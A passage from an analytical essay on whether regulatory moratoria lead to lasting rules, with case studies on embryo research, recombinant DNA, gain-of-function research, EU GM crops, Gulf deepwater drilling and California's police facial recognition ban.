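The reopening was brief. An NIH panel proposed guidelines for embryo research in 1994, but President Bill Clinton refused to fund the creation of embryos for research. Since 1996, Congress has attached a rider to its yearly spending laws. The rider forbids funding research in which embryos are destroyed or exposed to risk above a limit taken partly from the fetal research rules. Congress later used a similar rider against germline editing.

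The funding block is strong evidence for the persistence claim, since it continued for 14 years after the board answered the question that had held up funding. But it is evidence against the price of reentry argument, because for most of that time researchers could not regain funding by meeting any set of conditions. The block also reduced the government's influence, since it could have attached conditions to research it funded. American clinics went ahead with private money, and the first American IVF baby was born in 1981. The main federal law written specifically for fertility clinics, passed in 1992, mostly requires them to report their success rates.

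### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and Berg postponed the experiment after other scientists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer.

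In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including James Watson, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment until the hazards had been better assessed or ways had been found to contain them. One kind would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other would join bacterial DNA to DNA from animal viruses. They also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, so they were requesting oversight of their own work from the beginning.

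About 150 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. The organisers limited the discussion to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Several lawyers warned the scientists that they could be sued if a worker fell ill. Participants then agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume, with precautions matched to the estimated danger, but that a few experiments should still wait. The voluntary moratorium had lasted about seven months.

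In June 1976, NIH issued guidelines written by a committee made up almost entirely of scientists. The guidelines sorted experiments into four levels of laboratory security, from ordinary benches to sealed rooms with airlocks, and required weakened bacteria for the riskier work. They prohibited some experiments, including any deliberate release of the new organisms. Universities also had to set up local committees to check compliance. The guidelines bound only researchers at institutions with federal funding, and the main penalty was losing that funding.

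These rules were strict at first. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene had to fly to Porton Down, a British military research site, to use a secure enough laboratory, and then found that its samples were contaminated. Genentech, a young company, succeeded first by using synthetic DNA, which the guidelines hardly restricted.

#### The bargain in Cambridge

Harvard's plan for a secure laboratory, of the kind the guidelines required, alarmed some residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts. Mayor Alfred Vellucci held televised hearings, and in July 1976 the city council asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to stop the riskier experiments for three months. It later extended the request. A board of local citizens, none of whom worked in the field, questioned scientists on both sides and reported in January 1977. The council passed an ordinance the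 next month.

Cambridge comes closest to fitting the "price of reentry" argument of any case in the history of recombinant DNA. A public body stopped the work, and the universities could resume it only under rules they had not written. These rules were modest, though. The ordinance made the NIH guidelines legally binding on everyone in the city, including companies, and added some monitoring and a city committee. The committee still issues permits, and Cambridge has since become one of the world's largest centres of biotechnology. That growth is hard to reconcile with the fear that a moratorium must cripple the industry it covers, although the universities would have attracted companies anyway.

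#### A higher price avoided

Congress considered more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977. The one that worried scientists most came from Senator Edward Kennedy, who wanted a separate federal commission to regulate the research, including work by private companies. Scientific societies lobbied hard against it. They also had new evidence, because specialists who met that summer judged that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. Kennedy withdrew his support for the bill in September, and Congress passed none of the bills.

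The claim that Asilomar saved biology from regulation is plausible but unproven, because nobody can observe how Congress would have reacted if the scientists had kept quiet. The guidelines gave legislators less reason to act, and the scientists may have escaped harsh rules by accepting mild ones early, as the salmon industry could in Buisseret and Bernhardt's model. But the public had also learned from the 1974 letter, which Watson came to regret signing, that there was something to fear. Without the letter, there might have been no hearings in Cambridge and no Kennedy bill.

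Who wrote the rules probably mattered more than the moratorium itself. In Romer and Rosenthal's terms, the scientists were both the group shut out and the agenda setter, so a full stop gave nobody else power over them. They wrote rules that many of their colleagues found burdensome, which suggests that a good number of them were really worried.

NIH loosened the rules as the evidence improved, with a substantial relaxation in late 1978. Its scientists then found that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus were far less infectious than the virus itself, and by 1982 most recombinant DNA work needed no federal approval in advance. Meanwhile, the advisory committee had started reviewing human gene therapy trials. It lost the power to approve them in 1997, and NIH ended its case-by-case review in 2019, saying that it duplicated oversight by the Food and Drug Administration and local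 committees.

The local committees have outlasted all these changes, and their responsibilities may soon grow. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), issued in August, proposes replacing the guidelines with a policy on all biohazards, including natural germs that cause disease in people, while "removing red tape for low-risk research". Institutions would no longer submit yearly lists of committee members but would need federal approval of a written assurance every four years, according to a comparison of the guidelines and the proposed policy from NIH (2026). NIH is accepting comments until October 19, 2026.

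This is a mixed result for the persistence claim. The strict rules mostly disappeared once scientists had reason to think the danger was small, which was reasonable. The committees survived because they found other work to do. Higgs's ratchet predicts something similar, but gene therapy and dangerous germs are real hazards and would presumably have needed some oversight even if Berg had never written his letter.

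### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function experiments make a virus or other germ more infectious, more harmful or able to infect new species. Researchers do this to learn which natural strains to watch and how to design vaccines. Critics fear that an altered germ could escape and start a pandemic. American scientists and officials have stopped some of this research three times since 2012, and stricter rules have followed or accompanied each stop.

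#### The pauses of 2012 and 2014

In 2011 it became known that teams in Wisconsin and the Netherlands had made H5N1 bird flu able to spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause to give governments time to consider the matter, but it lasted a year. When the researchers ended it, they said that colleagues whose governments had not yet settled the rules, including anyone with American funding, should keep waiting. The US health department published its criteria for funding H5N1 experiments a month later, in February 2013.

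Accidents prompted the next pause. In 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention exposed its workers to anthrax and sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and NIH found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October the White House paused funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. Chemistry World's *US biomedical agency lifts three-year-old funding freeze on ‘gain-of-function’ studies* reports that the pause was supposed to be temporary and that the government began a formal assessment of risks and benefits at the same time.

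The pause lasted until December 19, 2017. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ties the end of the pause to a review framework that the health department issued that day, and BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017) calls the framework "a condition for the lifting of the ban". Under the framework, an expert panel would judge the safety, benefits and ethics of any proposal to create or use an enhanced germ that was likely to be both highly contagious and highly dangerous. Formally, this is what the price of reentry argument predicts.

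In practice, few of the paused projects went through the HHS review that followed. The pause had stopped 21 projects, but according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*, NIH granted exceptions to ten of them while it was still in force. ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, from the office that ran the reviews, lists only four projects that the panel considered, two of which the 2014 pause had affected. About nine of the original 21 apparently never came before the panel. Some may have ended or changed course, and others probably fell outside the framework, which was narrower than the pause.

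Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office thought the framework was too loose. In January 2023, they objected that agencies had to refer research "reasonably anticipated" to create dangerous germs without a clear standard for what that meant, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds*. The panel had reviewed three proposals by then, all from NIH, and The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says* reports that its advice was not binding. A later GAO report found that the department did not always share key information from its risk reviews with the public.

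The 2014 pause therefore seems to have changed the rules only slightly. The health department had been reviewing some bird flu experiments since 2013, so the main change in 2017 was to extend that review to other pathogens. Three years is a long delay to set up a panel that then saw fewer than one project a year. Supporters of the pause could answer that its main benefit was to prevent dangerous work while it lasted, but that benefit would not depend on the rules that followed.

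#### Stricter rules without a pause

The COVID-19 pandemic did more than the pause to tighten the rules. In May 2024 the White House issued a policy that covered many more experiments than before. UNMC's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, a repost of a *Science* article, traces the policy to the pandemic and to concern about American-funded studies of bat viruses in Wuhan, China. There was no general funding pause in 2024, so nobody was waiting for funding to resume. The government set stricter conditions for its own grants and gave institutions a year to prepare.

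That is a problem for the view that a funder needs leverage. An industry can fight a new law in the legislature, and in the earlier salmon example the chair has to win the consent of a pivotal voter. Researchers with federal grants have no such veto. They can lobby, complain, or refuse the money, but an agency that wants to add a review panel usually can.

#### The stop of 2025 and the ban of 2026

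The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. Officials were to end, rather than suspend, funding for such research by foreign entities in "countries of concern" or in countries with inadequate oversight. In June NIH (2025) announced that it would terminate those projects and suspend the others. The suspensions would last "at least until implementation of the new policy", according to NIH wording that the University of Maine passed on to its researchers.

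The definition in the order was broad, and officials disagreed about how to apply it. Staff at NIH's infectious disease institute listed projects that might qualify, then removed those they judged harmless. According to an NIH statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the agency's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, told them to submit the full list. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis, and reported that Memoli had flagged another 172 for possible suspension.

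Tuberculosis is unlikely to cause the next pandemic because it spreads slowly and doctors can usually cure it. But to learn how a new drug works, researchers often expose the bacterium to it and study the survivors, which can produce a resistant strain. In July 2025, the American Society for Microbiology wrote to NIH on behalf of 40 organisations that the research suspensions were making the country more vulnerable to infectious disease (ASM, 2025).

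The replacement policy was more than ten months late. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, 2026, lists seven outcomes, including making a germ more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, and recreating an extinct one. The government will not fund research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of these outcomes if the research could also cause serious harm to society. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls this the first explicit prohibition of its kind.

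Research that only might produce such an outcome can still get funding, but first the scientist and a local committee of at least five people have to write a risk assessment and a plan for preventing the banned outcome. A single national review body then advises the funding agency, ideally within 90 days. Institutions that break the rules can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for new life-science grants for up to five years.

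The 2025 suspension therefore ends in two ways. A tuberculosis project may resume if its researchers complete the paperwork, change their experiments, and can show that the work stays clear of the seven outcomes. Under the policy, the required plan is not a way to get permission for dangerous work, so projects that meet the definition cannot resume, and for them the temporary stop has become a ban on federal funding.

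How many projects end up in each group will depend on the reviewers. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter controls, says in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that the policy could be applied in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The microbiologists' society told CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, that the country should fund safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* also reports the government's answer that the policy does not ban developing essential medical products.

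Some supporters of the 2025 suspensions did want a permanent regulator. The Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’* reports that Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky called them "excellent news" and had repeatedly introduced bills to create an independent agency to review risky projects before they received federal money. The executive order is better evidence of intention than Paul's reaction, because it called for the suspension and the new policy together. But it doesn't show that anyone wanted the suspension as leverage over scientists, since the administration could withdraw their grants and so didn't need their agreement.

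The policy covers only some privately funded research. Institutions that take federal money for life-science research must report potentially dangerous projects even when someone else pays for them, but the policy states that stopping all such research in the United States would require a new law. Companies with no federal grants have not had to stop, so the government cannot offer to let them resume in exchange for accepting rules. It would have to win a vote in Congress to impose rules on them.

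This research has been under oversight since 2012, but the rules have changed repeatedly. The 2026 policy replaces the frameworks of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, and officials must review it at least every four years. A new administration could loosen it, as NIH loosened the recombinant DNA guidelines, although there is less agreement about the evidence now than there was then. Nobody has shown that enhanced viruses are safe, and the dispute over COVID-19's origin keeps the subject political.

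The projects were still suspended in early October 2026. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspension will end once agencies have published their guidance and the national review body exists. The body is due by October 18. The policy gives agencies 120 days to publish the guidance in one place and 180 in another, so even if every agency is on time, the suspension could last until November 17 or mid-January 2027.

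## Moratoria on industries that ended in new rules and agencies

Industries are a better test of the "price of reentry" argument than laboratories, because a company funded by its own sales has more ways to resist new rules than a scientist on a federal grant. It can sue or move abroad. Two moratoria that fit the argument more closely than most are Europe's halt to approvals of genetically modified (GM) crops, which began in 1998, and the American halt to deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. In both cases, some of the stopped work resumed under stricter rules and new oversight bodies. But the GM moratorium came amid a run of food scares and the drilling moratorium followed a disaster, and those events might have led to much the same regulation without a moratorium.

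### Genetically modified crops in Europe

In the late 1990s, a company that wanted to sell a GM crop in the European Union (EU) applied to a single member government. If other governments objected, the European Commission, the EU's executive, drafted a decision for all the member governments to vote on. The EU approved several crops this way, including insect-resistant maize, and then stopped. BioCentury's *Timeline lengthens for GM approvals* (1999) dates the last crop approval to April 1998. The American government later dated the halt from October 1998, when the Netherlands approved some GM carnations.

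Nobody formally declared a moratorium on new GM approvals. France asked for one at a meeting of environment ministers in Luxembourg in June 1999, but The Independent reported that the ministers rejected it after Britain objected that it would be illegal. Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg then issued a joint statement, reproduced in eu.dk's *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999), asking the Commission for full draft rules on labelling GM products and tracing them from seed to shop. They said they would act to have new approvals suspended until the EU adopted such rules.

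Few governments have stated a price of reentry so plainly. Seven others, including Germany and Spain, signed a separate, milder-sounding statement. They promised a "thoroughly precautionary approach" and said they would authorise nothing until somebody had demonstrated that it had no adverse effect on health or the environment. Their condition was harder to meet than a demand for a labelling law, because no study can rule out every possible harm.

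The five governments held 30 of the 87 votes in the EU's council of ministers, and 26 were enough to block an approval. Without Greece, the other four would have been one vote short. But a blocking minority should only have caused a delay, because the 1990 directive on GM releases required the Commission to adopt its own draft if ministers failed to act within three months. In 1997, the Commission had approved a GM maize that most governments opposed.

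The Commission said in 1999 that it had a "clear legal obligation" to keep processing more than a dozen pending applications, according to BioWorld, a biotechnology news service. In practice, it stopped forcing decisions on them. One of its spokesmen told The Independent that the five governments' statement would merely underline "current practice", since there was no majority for new products. The Commission had also put new applications on hold after a laboratory study suggested that pollen from GM maize could kill monarch butterflies. Later fieldwork found that few caterpillars would be exposed to enough pollen to be harmed, but the halt no longer depended on that concern by then.

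#### A price that kept rising

Ministers expected a wait of two or three years. The Irish Times' *EU to bring in moratorium on the approval of new GM foods* reported that GM products already on the market could stay there, and that Germany's environment minister said the revised approval law was at least 18 months away. The moratorium lasted until May 2004.

It took that long partly because the governments asked for more rules. When the Commission offered a plan to restart approvals in 2000, the five also wanted companies made liable for environmental damage, BioWorld reported. The EU adopted its new approval law in 2001, but the five kept blocking approvals and Austria joined them. Times Higher Education (2003) reported that by March 2003 the Commission had 19 applications waiting, ten of them for cultivation, and that Germany and Belgium had also wanted to hold out for the remaining rules.

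| Law | Proposed | Adopted | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 2001/18 | February 1998 | March 2001 | Wider risk assessment, monitoring after sale, approvals limited to ten years |
| Regulation 178/2002 | November 2000 | January 2002 | The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), and basic traceability for all food |
| Regulation 1829/2003 | July 2001 | September 2003 | EFSA review of GM food and feed, and labels even where no altered DNA is detectable |
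| Regulation 1830/2003 | July 2001 | September 2003 | Records that identify GM products at each sale, kept for five years |

The two 2003 regulations took effect in April 2004, the same month the EU adopted a directive on environmental liability. On May 19 the Commission, acting alone, approved imports of Bt11, a GM sweetcorn, using much the same power it had declined to use for five years. Denmark, France, Greece and Luxembourg had voted against the approval, although they now had the rules they had asked for.

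The new rules did not win the votes of the governments that had demanded them, but they probably made it politically easier for the Commission to overrule those governments. The companies waiting for approval were not part of the bargain, and none could have reopened the market by accepting stricter terms for its own seeds.

#### What the food scares would have caused anyway

In March 1996 the British government said that beef from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease, had probably given people a fatal brain disease. The first large shipments of GM soybeans reached Europe that autumn. In May 1999, a few weeks before the ministers met in Luxembourg, Belgium discovered that dioxins in animal feed had contaminated its chickens and eggs. People who had stopped trusting officials about beef were unlikely to trust them about GM maize, so the food scares may have caused both the moratorium and the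 regulation that followed it.

The moratorium had very little to do with the creation of EFSA. The European Parliament had criticised the Commission's handling of BSE in 1997, and the Commission responded by separating its scientific advisers from the officials responsible for farming. A separate food authority was the next step in that reform. The five governments had not asked for EFSA, which covers everything from pesticides to salmonella.

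The moratorium cannot have prompted Directive 2001/18 either, because the Commission proposed it eight months before October 1998. According to CORDIS, the EU's research news service, Austria's environment minister was already chairing talks on labelling, time-limited approvals and public consultation before the 1999 statement. Ministers agreed on the main changes at the June 1999 meeting. Soon afterwards, a British minister told Parliament that the changes would improve risk assessment and extend it to indirect and delayed effects (Hansard, 1999). The moratorium may have sped up the final text, but the main contents were settled by June 1999.

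The labelling and traceability regulations are the rules most likely to have resulted from the moratorium. The five governments had asked for them, and the Commission drafted them while the blockade was in force. But some regulation was likely even without the moratorium. The Commission was already promoting tighter labelling and traceability in 1999 as an alternative to a general suspension, according to CORDIS's *Commissioner calls for explanation of GMO hypocrisy* (1999). Japan, which had not stopped approving GM foods, made labels for them compulsory in 2001. And the EU's 2002 food law requires businesses to record where all their food comes from, including food that was never under a moratorium.

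Japan, however, exempted cooking oil because refining removes the altered DNA. The EU requires a label on oil made from GM crops, and on any other ingredient that is more than 0.9% GM, even if the GM material got there by accident. This extra strictness is the most plausible effect of the moratorium. A blocking minority could reject weak rules without losing anything, because approvals would stay frozen in the meantime. In the agenda-setter model, whoever prefers the default has this advantage. But Europeans were also more hostile to GM food than most people elsewhere, and their governments might have insisted on strict labels even without the moratorium.

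#### The trade ruling

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2003. The EU was able to deny that there was a moratorium because nobody had formally adopted one. In September 2006, a WTO panel found that a general de facto moratorium had been in effect from June 1999 until at least August 2003, when the panel was set up (WTO, 2006). The panel also found that the moratorium had caused undue delay, as had the handling of 24 of the 27 individual products in the complaint.

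The panel also ruled against several governments' bans on GM products the EU had already approved, because the governments had not based the bans on proper risk assessments. It rejected most of the other claims. The complainants had not challenged the EU's approval law itself, as the Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations* points out, and the panel did not decide whether GM crops were safe.

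The ruling prohibited delay but not strict rules. Trade law therefore gives other governments facing the same choice a reason to end an undeclared moratorium by writing regulations, since a published procedure is easier to defend than unanswered applications. The ruling came too late to have that effect in the EU, which had proposed its rules two years before the complaint and resumed approvals two years before the decision. Canada settled in 2009 and Argentina in 2010. The Office of the US Trade Representative's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* still listed the US case as pending in 2025.

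#### Imports returned but planting did not

Since 2004 the EU has approved dozens of GM crops for import as food or animal feed. Most of the soy that European livestock eat comes from countries that grow GM varieties. Shoppers rarely notice, because meat, milk and eggs from those animals need no GM label. Food companies have mostly avoided ingredients that would need a label.

In the same period, the EU approved just one new GM crop for cultivation, a potato called Amflora that the German company BASF developed to make starch for paper and glue. The Commission approved it in March 2010, BASF gave up selling it in 2012, and an EU court annulled the approval in 2013 because the Commission had not followed its own procedure. The only GM crop that European farmers grew commercially in 2025 was MON810, a maize that the EU had approved before the moratorium. Nearly all of it was in Spain and Portugal.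 Czech farmers began planting GM maize in 2005, but iDNES.cz's *Jednodušší genetické úpravy rostlin dostaly v EU zelenou* reports that the area has since fallen to zero and attributes this to paperwork.

Pioneer, an American seed company, applied in 2001 for EU approval to grow another maize, known as 1507. An EU court ruled in 2013 that the Commission had unlawfully failed to move the application forward, and in February 2014, 19 of the 28 governments opposed approval. They did not have enough weighted votes to reject it, so the Commission was supposed to approve it, but it never has. By then companies were leaving. BASF had moved the headquarters of its plant science business to North Carolina in 2012, and Monsanto had withdrawn its applications to grow new GM crops in Europe in 2013.

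In 2010 the Commission proposed letting each country ban cultivation of GM crops on its own territory. Some supporters hoped that governments with that right would stop blocking approvals for everyone else. France, Germany, Britain and Belgium held up the proposal in 2012, according to Greens/EFA's *GMO Campaign Blog* (2012), from the Green group in the European Parliament. The EU adopted it in March 2015. A government can now ask a company to leave its territory out of an application. If the company refuses, the government can impose a ban for reasons such as land use or farm policy, without claiming that the crop is dangerous.

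Seventeen countries used the new right for their whole territory that year, as did Scotland, Wales, Northern Ireland and the Belgian region of Wallonia. The seventeen included Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg, whose governments had asked for labels and traceability in 1999. They had received both and still did not want their farmers to grow the crops. This suggests that labelling was not the main objection, though it doesn't prove that the 1999 condition was insincere, because different politicians were in office by 2015. A price of reentry only works if the governments that set it are willing to let the industry return once their conditions are met.

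#### The first large exemption

In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the 2001 directive also covers crops made by newer methods such as gene editing, which can change a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species. The EU has since decided to relax the rules for many of these crops. The European Parliament approved the change on June 17, 2026, by 431 votes to 201 with 29 abstentions, according to Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026).

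The regulation divides plants made with "new genomic techniques" into two categories. Plants with a limited number of changes that could also have arisen through conventional breeding will be exempt from the GM rules once officials have verified them, though seed bags will need a label. Plants that tolerate weedkiller or produce their own insecticide cannot qualify for this exemption. Plants with more complex changes will still need risk assessment, approval and labels. Countries may still ban their cultivation, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*.

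According to the European Commission, the new rules entered into force on July 16, 2026 but will apply only from July 17, 2028, and the old GM rules cover all these plants until then. Officials were still collecting evidence for the detailed procedures in September.

This only partly supports the persistence claim. EFSA considers the simpler gene-edited plants no riskier than conventional ones, so for those plants the 2001 rules will have outlasted their safety rationale by some years. But legislators eventually responded to the evidence. The rules on older kinds of GM crop also serve people who want to know what they are eating, a reason that remains even when a crop proves safe.

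### Deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico

On April 20, 2010, an explosion destroyed the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, and killed 11 people. Nearly 5 million barrels of oil escaped over the next three months. On May 27, President Barack Obama announced a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. The Interior Department, which manages the federal seabed, stopped 33 exploratory wells in more than 500 feet of water and refused permits for new ones, but wells that were already producing continued to operate. Unlike the leasing bans that Congress had renewed since the 1980s, the moratorium stopped companies from drilling in areas they had already leased.

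Hornbeck Offshore Services, whose boats supply the rigs, sued with several other companies. On June 22 Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium. He found that the department had not explained why the failure of one rig made all the others an immediate danger. The department had also given the false impression that a group of outside engineers endorsed the six-month stop, when they had reviewed only its safety recommendations.

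Interior Secretary Ken Salazar withdrew the order on July 12 and issued a new one that ran until November 30. He defined the banned rigs by their equipment instead of by water depth, but the new order stopped largely the same ones. The injunction therefore delayed the department by three weeks and led it to write down better reasons. Salazar lifted the second order on October 12, seven weeks early.

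Companies that resumed drilling had to meet more requirements. An engineer had to certify the design of each well's steel casing and cement, and an independent specialist had to confirm that the blowout preventer, the stack of valves meant to seal a well in an emergency, could cut through the drill pipe. The chief executive had to certify that the company had complied with the rules. Each operator also had to adopt a written safety management programme by November 2011. The department had proposed a version of that programme in June 2009, ten months before the explosion, and oil companies had argued that it should stay voluntary.

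#### The months after the moratorium

Drilling did not restart when the moratorium ended, because until February 28, 2011, the department approved no new deepwater wells of the kind it had suspended. Critics called the delay a "permitorium". Officials said they were waiting for companies to show that they could stop a blowout on the seabed, which BP had taken 87 days to do. In November 2010 the department told operators that it would check whether they had the equipment to stop one.

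In July, while the moratorium was in force, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell had announced that they would spend $1 billion on a shared system for capping a runaway well. An early version was ready in February 2011, and Helix, a smaller contractor, offered a system of its own. Noble Energy used Helix's system to qualify for the first permit. Eleven days before Noble got the permit, Feldman had ordered the department to decide on five other applications within 30 days, so the court may also have sped up permitting.

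To get permits, companies had to obtain access to expensive equipment that hardly anyone had owned a year earlier. This requirement is probably the closest thing to a literal price of reentry in either case. Slow permitting probably also gave officials more leverage than the formal moratorium had, because the delays had no end date.

The industry also had its own reasons to buy the equipment. The spill eventually cost BP more than $60 billion, and no other oil company wanted to be as helpless in the same situation. Companies would probably have built some kind of capping system without a moratorium. The wait most likely made them build it faster and ensured that smaller operators paid for access too.

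#### Estimates of lost jobs and oil

Economists estimated the job losses while the moratorium was still in force, mostly by forecasting drilling companies' spending cuts and multiplying by the number of jobs each dollar normally supports. In a study for the American Energy Alliance, a pro-drilling advocacy group, Joseph Mason of Louisiana State University predicted that the Gulf states would lose about 8,000 jobs and $2.1 billion in output from a six-month stop. In July 2010, the Interior Department estimated internally that about 23,000 jobs could be lost. A federal report in September lowered the estimate to between 8,000 and 12,000, largely because rig owners had kept most of their crews, expecting to go back to work.

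Joseph Aldy, an economist at Harvard, later compared employment in the affected areas with employment elsewhere, before and after the spill. He found that jobs and wages rose slightly in the Louisiana parishes most dependent on offshore oil. The moratorium may still have done harm, because BP was spending billions of dollars on clean-up and compensation in the same places, and Aldy's method measures the combined effect. The multiplier method has the opposite weakness, because it counts the money that companies stopped spending on drilling but leaves out any spending that replaced it.

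The moratorium also led some owners to move their drilling rigs abroad. Diamond Offshore moved two in July 2010, one to Egypt and one to the Republic of Congo. Only a handful of rigs followed, since most owners expected the Gulf to reopen and the oil companies could not take their leases with them.

The federal Energy Information Administration forecast that the moratorium's delay of new wells would reduce Gulf oil production by roughly 70,000 to 80,000 barrels a day in 2011. Production fell by about three times as much, from 1.55 million barrels a day in 2010 to 1.32 million in 2011, and did not pass the 2010 level again until 2016. The moratorium cannot account for all of that. Output from old wells declines every year, so total production falls unless companies drill new ones, and slow permitting prolonged the delay in drilling. Most of the missing oil stayed in the ground, where companies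 could produce it later.

#### Whether the moratorium produced the agencies

Before the spill, the Minerals Management Service leased the seabed to oil companies, collected their royalties and inspected their rigs. Its reputation was already poor. In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that agency employees had accepted gifts from energy companies they dealt with, and had taken drugs and had sex with those companies' employees, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies* (2026).

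Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced on May 11, 2010 that he would separate safety enforcement from leasing, and on May 19 he signed an order dividing the Minerals Management Service into three bodies, eight days before Obama announced the six-month drilling moratorium. The department had already briefly stopped issuing new drilling permits, but the reorganisation was not a condition for restarting them, and the companies did not have to agree to it. Drilling resumed before the reorganisation was finished in October 2011, when the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which handles leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement became separate agencies.

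Salazar ordered the separation of safety from leasing eight months before the independent commission on the spill reported in January 2011. NRDC's *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, a statement from an environmental campaign group, nevertheless traces the split to the commission. The commission favoured the separation, and its support may have helped Salazar complete the plan. The disaster and the earlier scandals explain the new agencies much better than the moratorium does.

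It is harder to tell whether the safety rules depended on the moratorium. Shallow-water drillers were free to resume at the end of May 2010, after a brief pause on permits, yet the new rules on well design, blowout preventers and safety management applied to them too. The department already had the legal power to set those conditions, and the spill had given it the political support. It also kept regulating after it had lost the leverage of the moratorium, issuing its most detailed well-control rule in 2016, five years after deepwater drilling resumed. The first Trump administration loosened that rule in 2019, and the Biden administration tightened parts of it in 2023.

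#### The agencies in 2026

The leasing and safety bureaus are no longer separate in law. The Trump administration announced in April 2026 that it would merge them. The Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* sets out the order, which Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed on July 10. The new agency takes over both bureaus' staff and powers. The office that collects royalties stays independent, so one part of the 2010 split remains.

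According to the order, reviews of the disaster found that its root causes were mainly company failures, not the way the old service was organised. The order also cited duplicate managers and computer systems at two bureaus with a common mission. Miyoko Sakashita of the Center for Biological Diversity told the Associated Press that the government had split the old service because "we couldn't trust the integrity of their work". The National Ocean Industries Association, which represents offshore companies, welcomed the merger as a way to reduce delays. According to Holland & Knight's *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator Faces an Outsize Challenge* (2026), energy lawyer Jim Noe said that officials had discussed reuniting the bureaus since 2011 and that the oil industry had not pushed for it.

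The split was easy to reverse because Congress had never written it into law. The House passed a bill in July 2010 that would have done so, but the Senate did not. An interior secretary created the two bureaus by signing an order, and another merged them the same way 16 years later. A lasting regime can therefore be much less secure than it looks if a later official can end it alone.

Burgum's order keeps all existing safety regulations in force, so for now the rules have outlasted the agency that enforced them. How well the new body enforces them will depend partly on its staff. The two bureaus together had about 1,000 employees in 2026, down from 1,500 under the Biden administration, according to Saving Seafood (2026), a fishing industry news service. *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026), from Jared Huffman's office, reports that senior Democrats asked Congress's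 auditors two days before Burgum signed the order to investigate whether the merger would weaken oversight. The order gives the new director until April 2027 to decide how the agency will separate its inspectors from the people who issue leases and permits.

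## Moratoria that ended without new rules, and rules that came without a moratorium

People who say that moratoria become permanent regulation usually cite the ones that did. Those that expire are easier to overlook because they leave no agency behind. Three recent moratoria, on facial recognition in California, cryptocurrency mining in New York and fracking in England, have so far ended or continued without producing the new regulatory system expected under the "price of reentry" argument.

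### Facial recognition in California

In 2019, California barred its police from using facial recognition with body cameras or any other camera an officer carries. Supporters of the law warned that the technology was racially biased and easy to abuse. The ban took effect in January 2020 and expired automatically three years later.

The American Civil Liberties Union sponsored a 2022 bill to make the ban permanent. According to Voice of San Diego, Senator Steven Bradford, who wrote the bill, amended it at the last minute to extend the ban by only three years, but it still fell two votes short. His legislative director said even three years was too long for some members.

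Legislators tried again in 2023 with two rival bills. One would have restored the ban until 2027. It passed the Assembly 41 to 17, with the minimum number of yes votes needed in the 80-seat chamber (Tenth Amendment Center, 2023), but never became law. Phil Ting, the Assembly member who wrote the 2019 ban, proposed instead to let the police use the technology within limits. Biometric Update's *California skeptic of facial recognition use by cops now sees an opportunity* reports an objection from a manager at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that Ting's bill would erode privacy. Ting's bill failed in February 2024, and another facial recognition bill failed that August.

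The ban's expiry therefore left the police freer than a compromise would have. "There are no regulations. There are no best practices", Ting told Government Technology in 2023. He offered his compromise only after the ban had lapsed, when police departments could already use the technology without his conditions. In the salmon example, this would be like the chair making his proposal after the farms had reopened.

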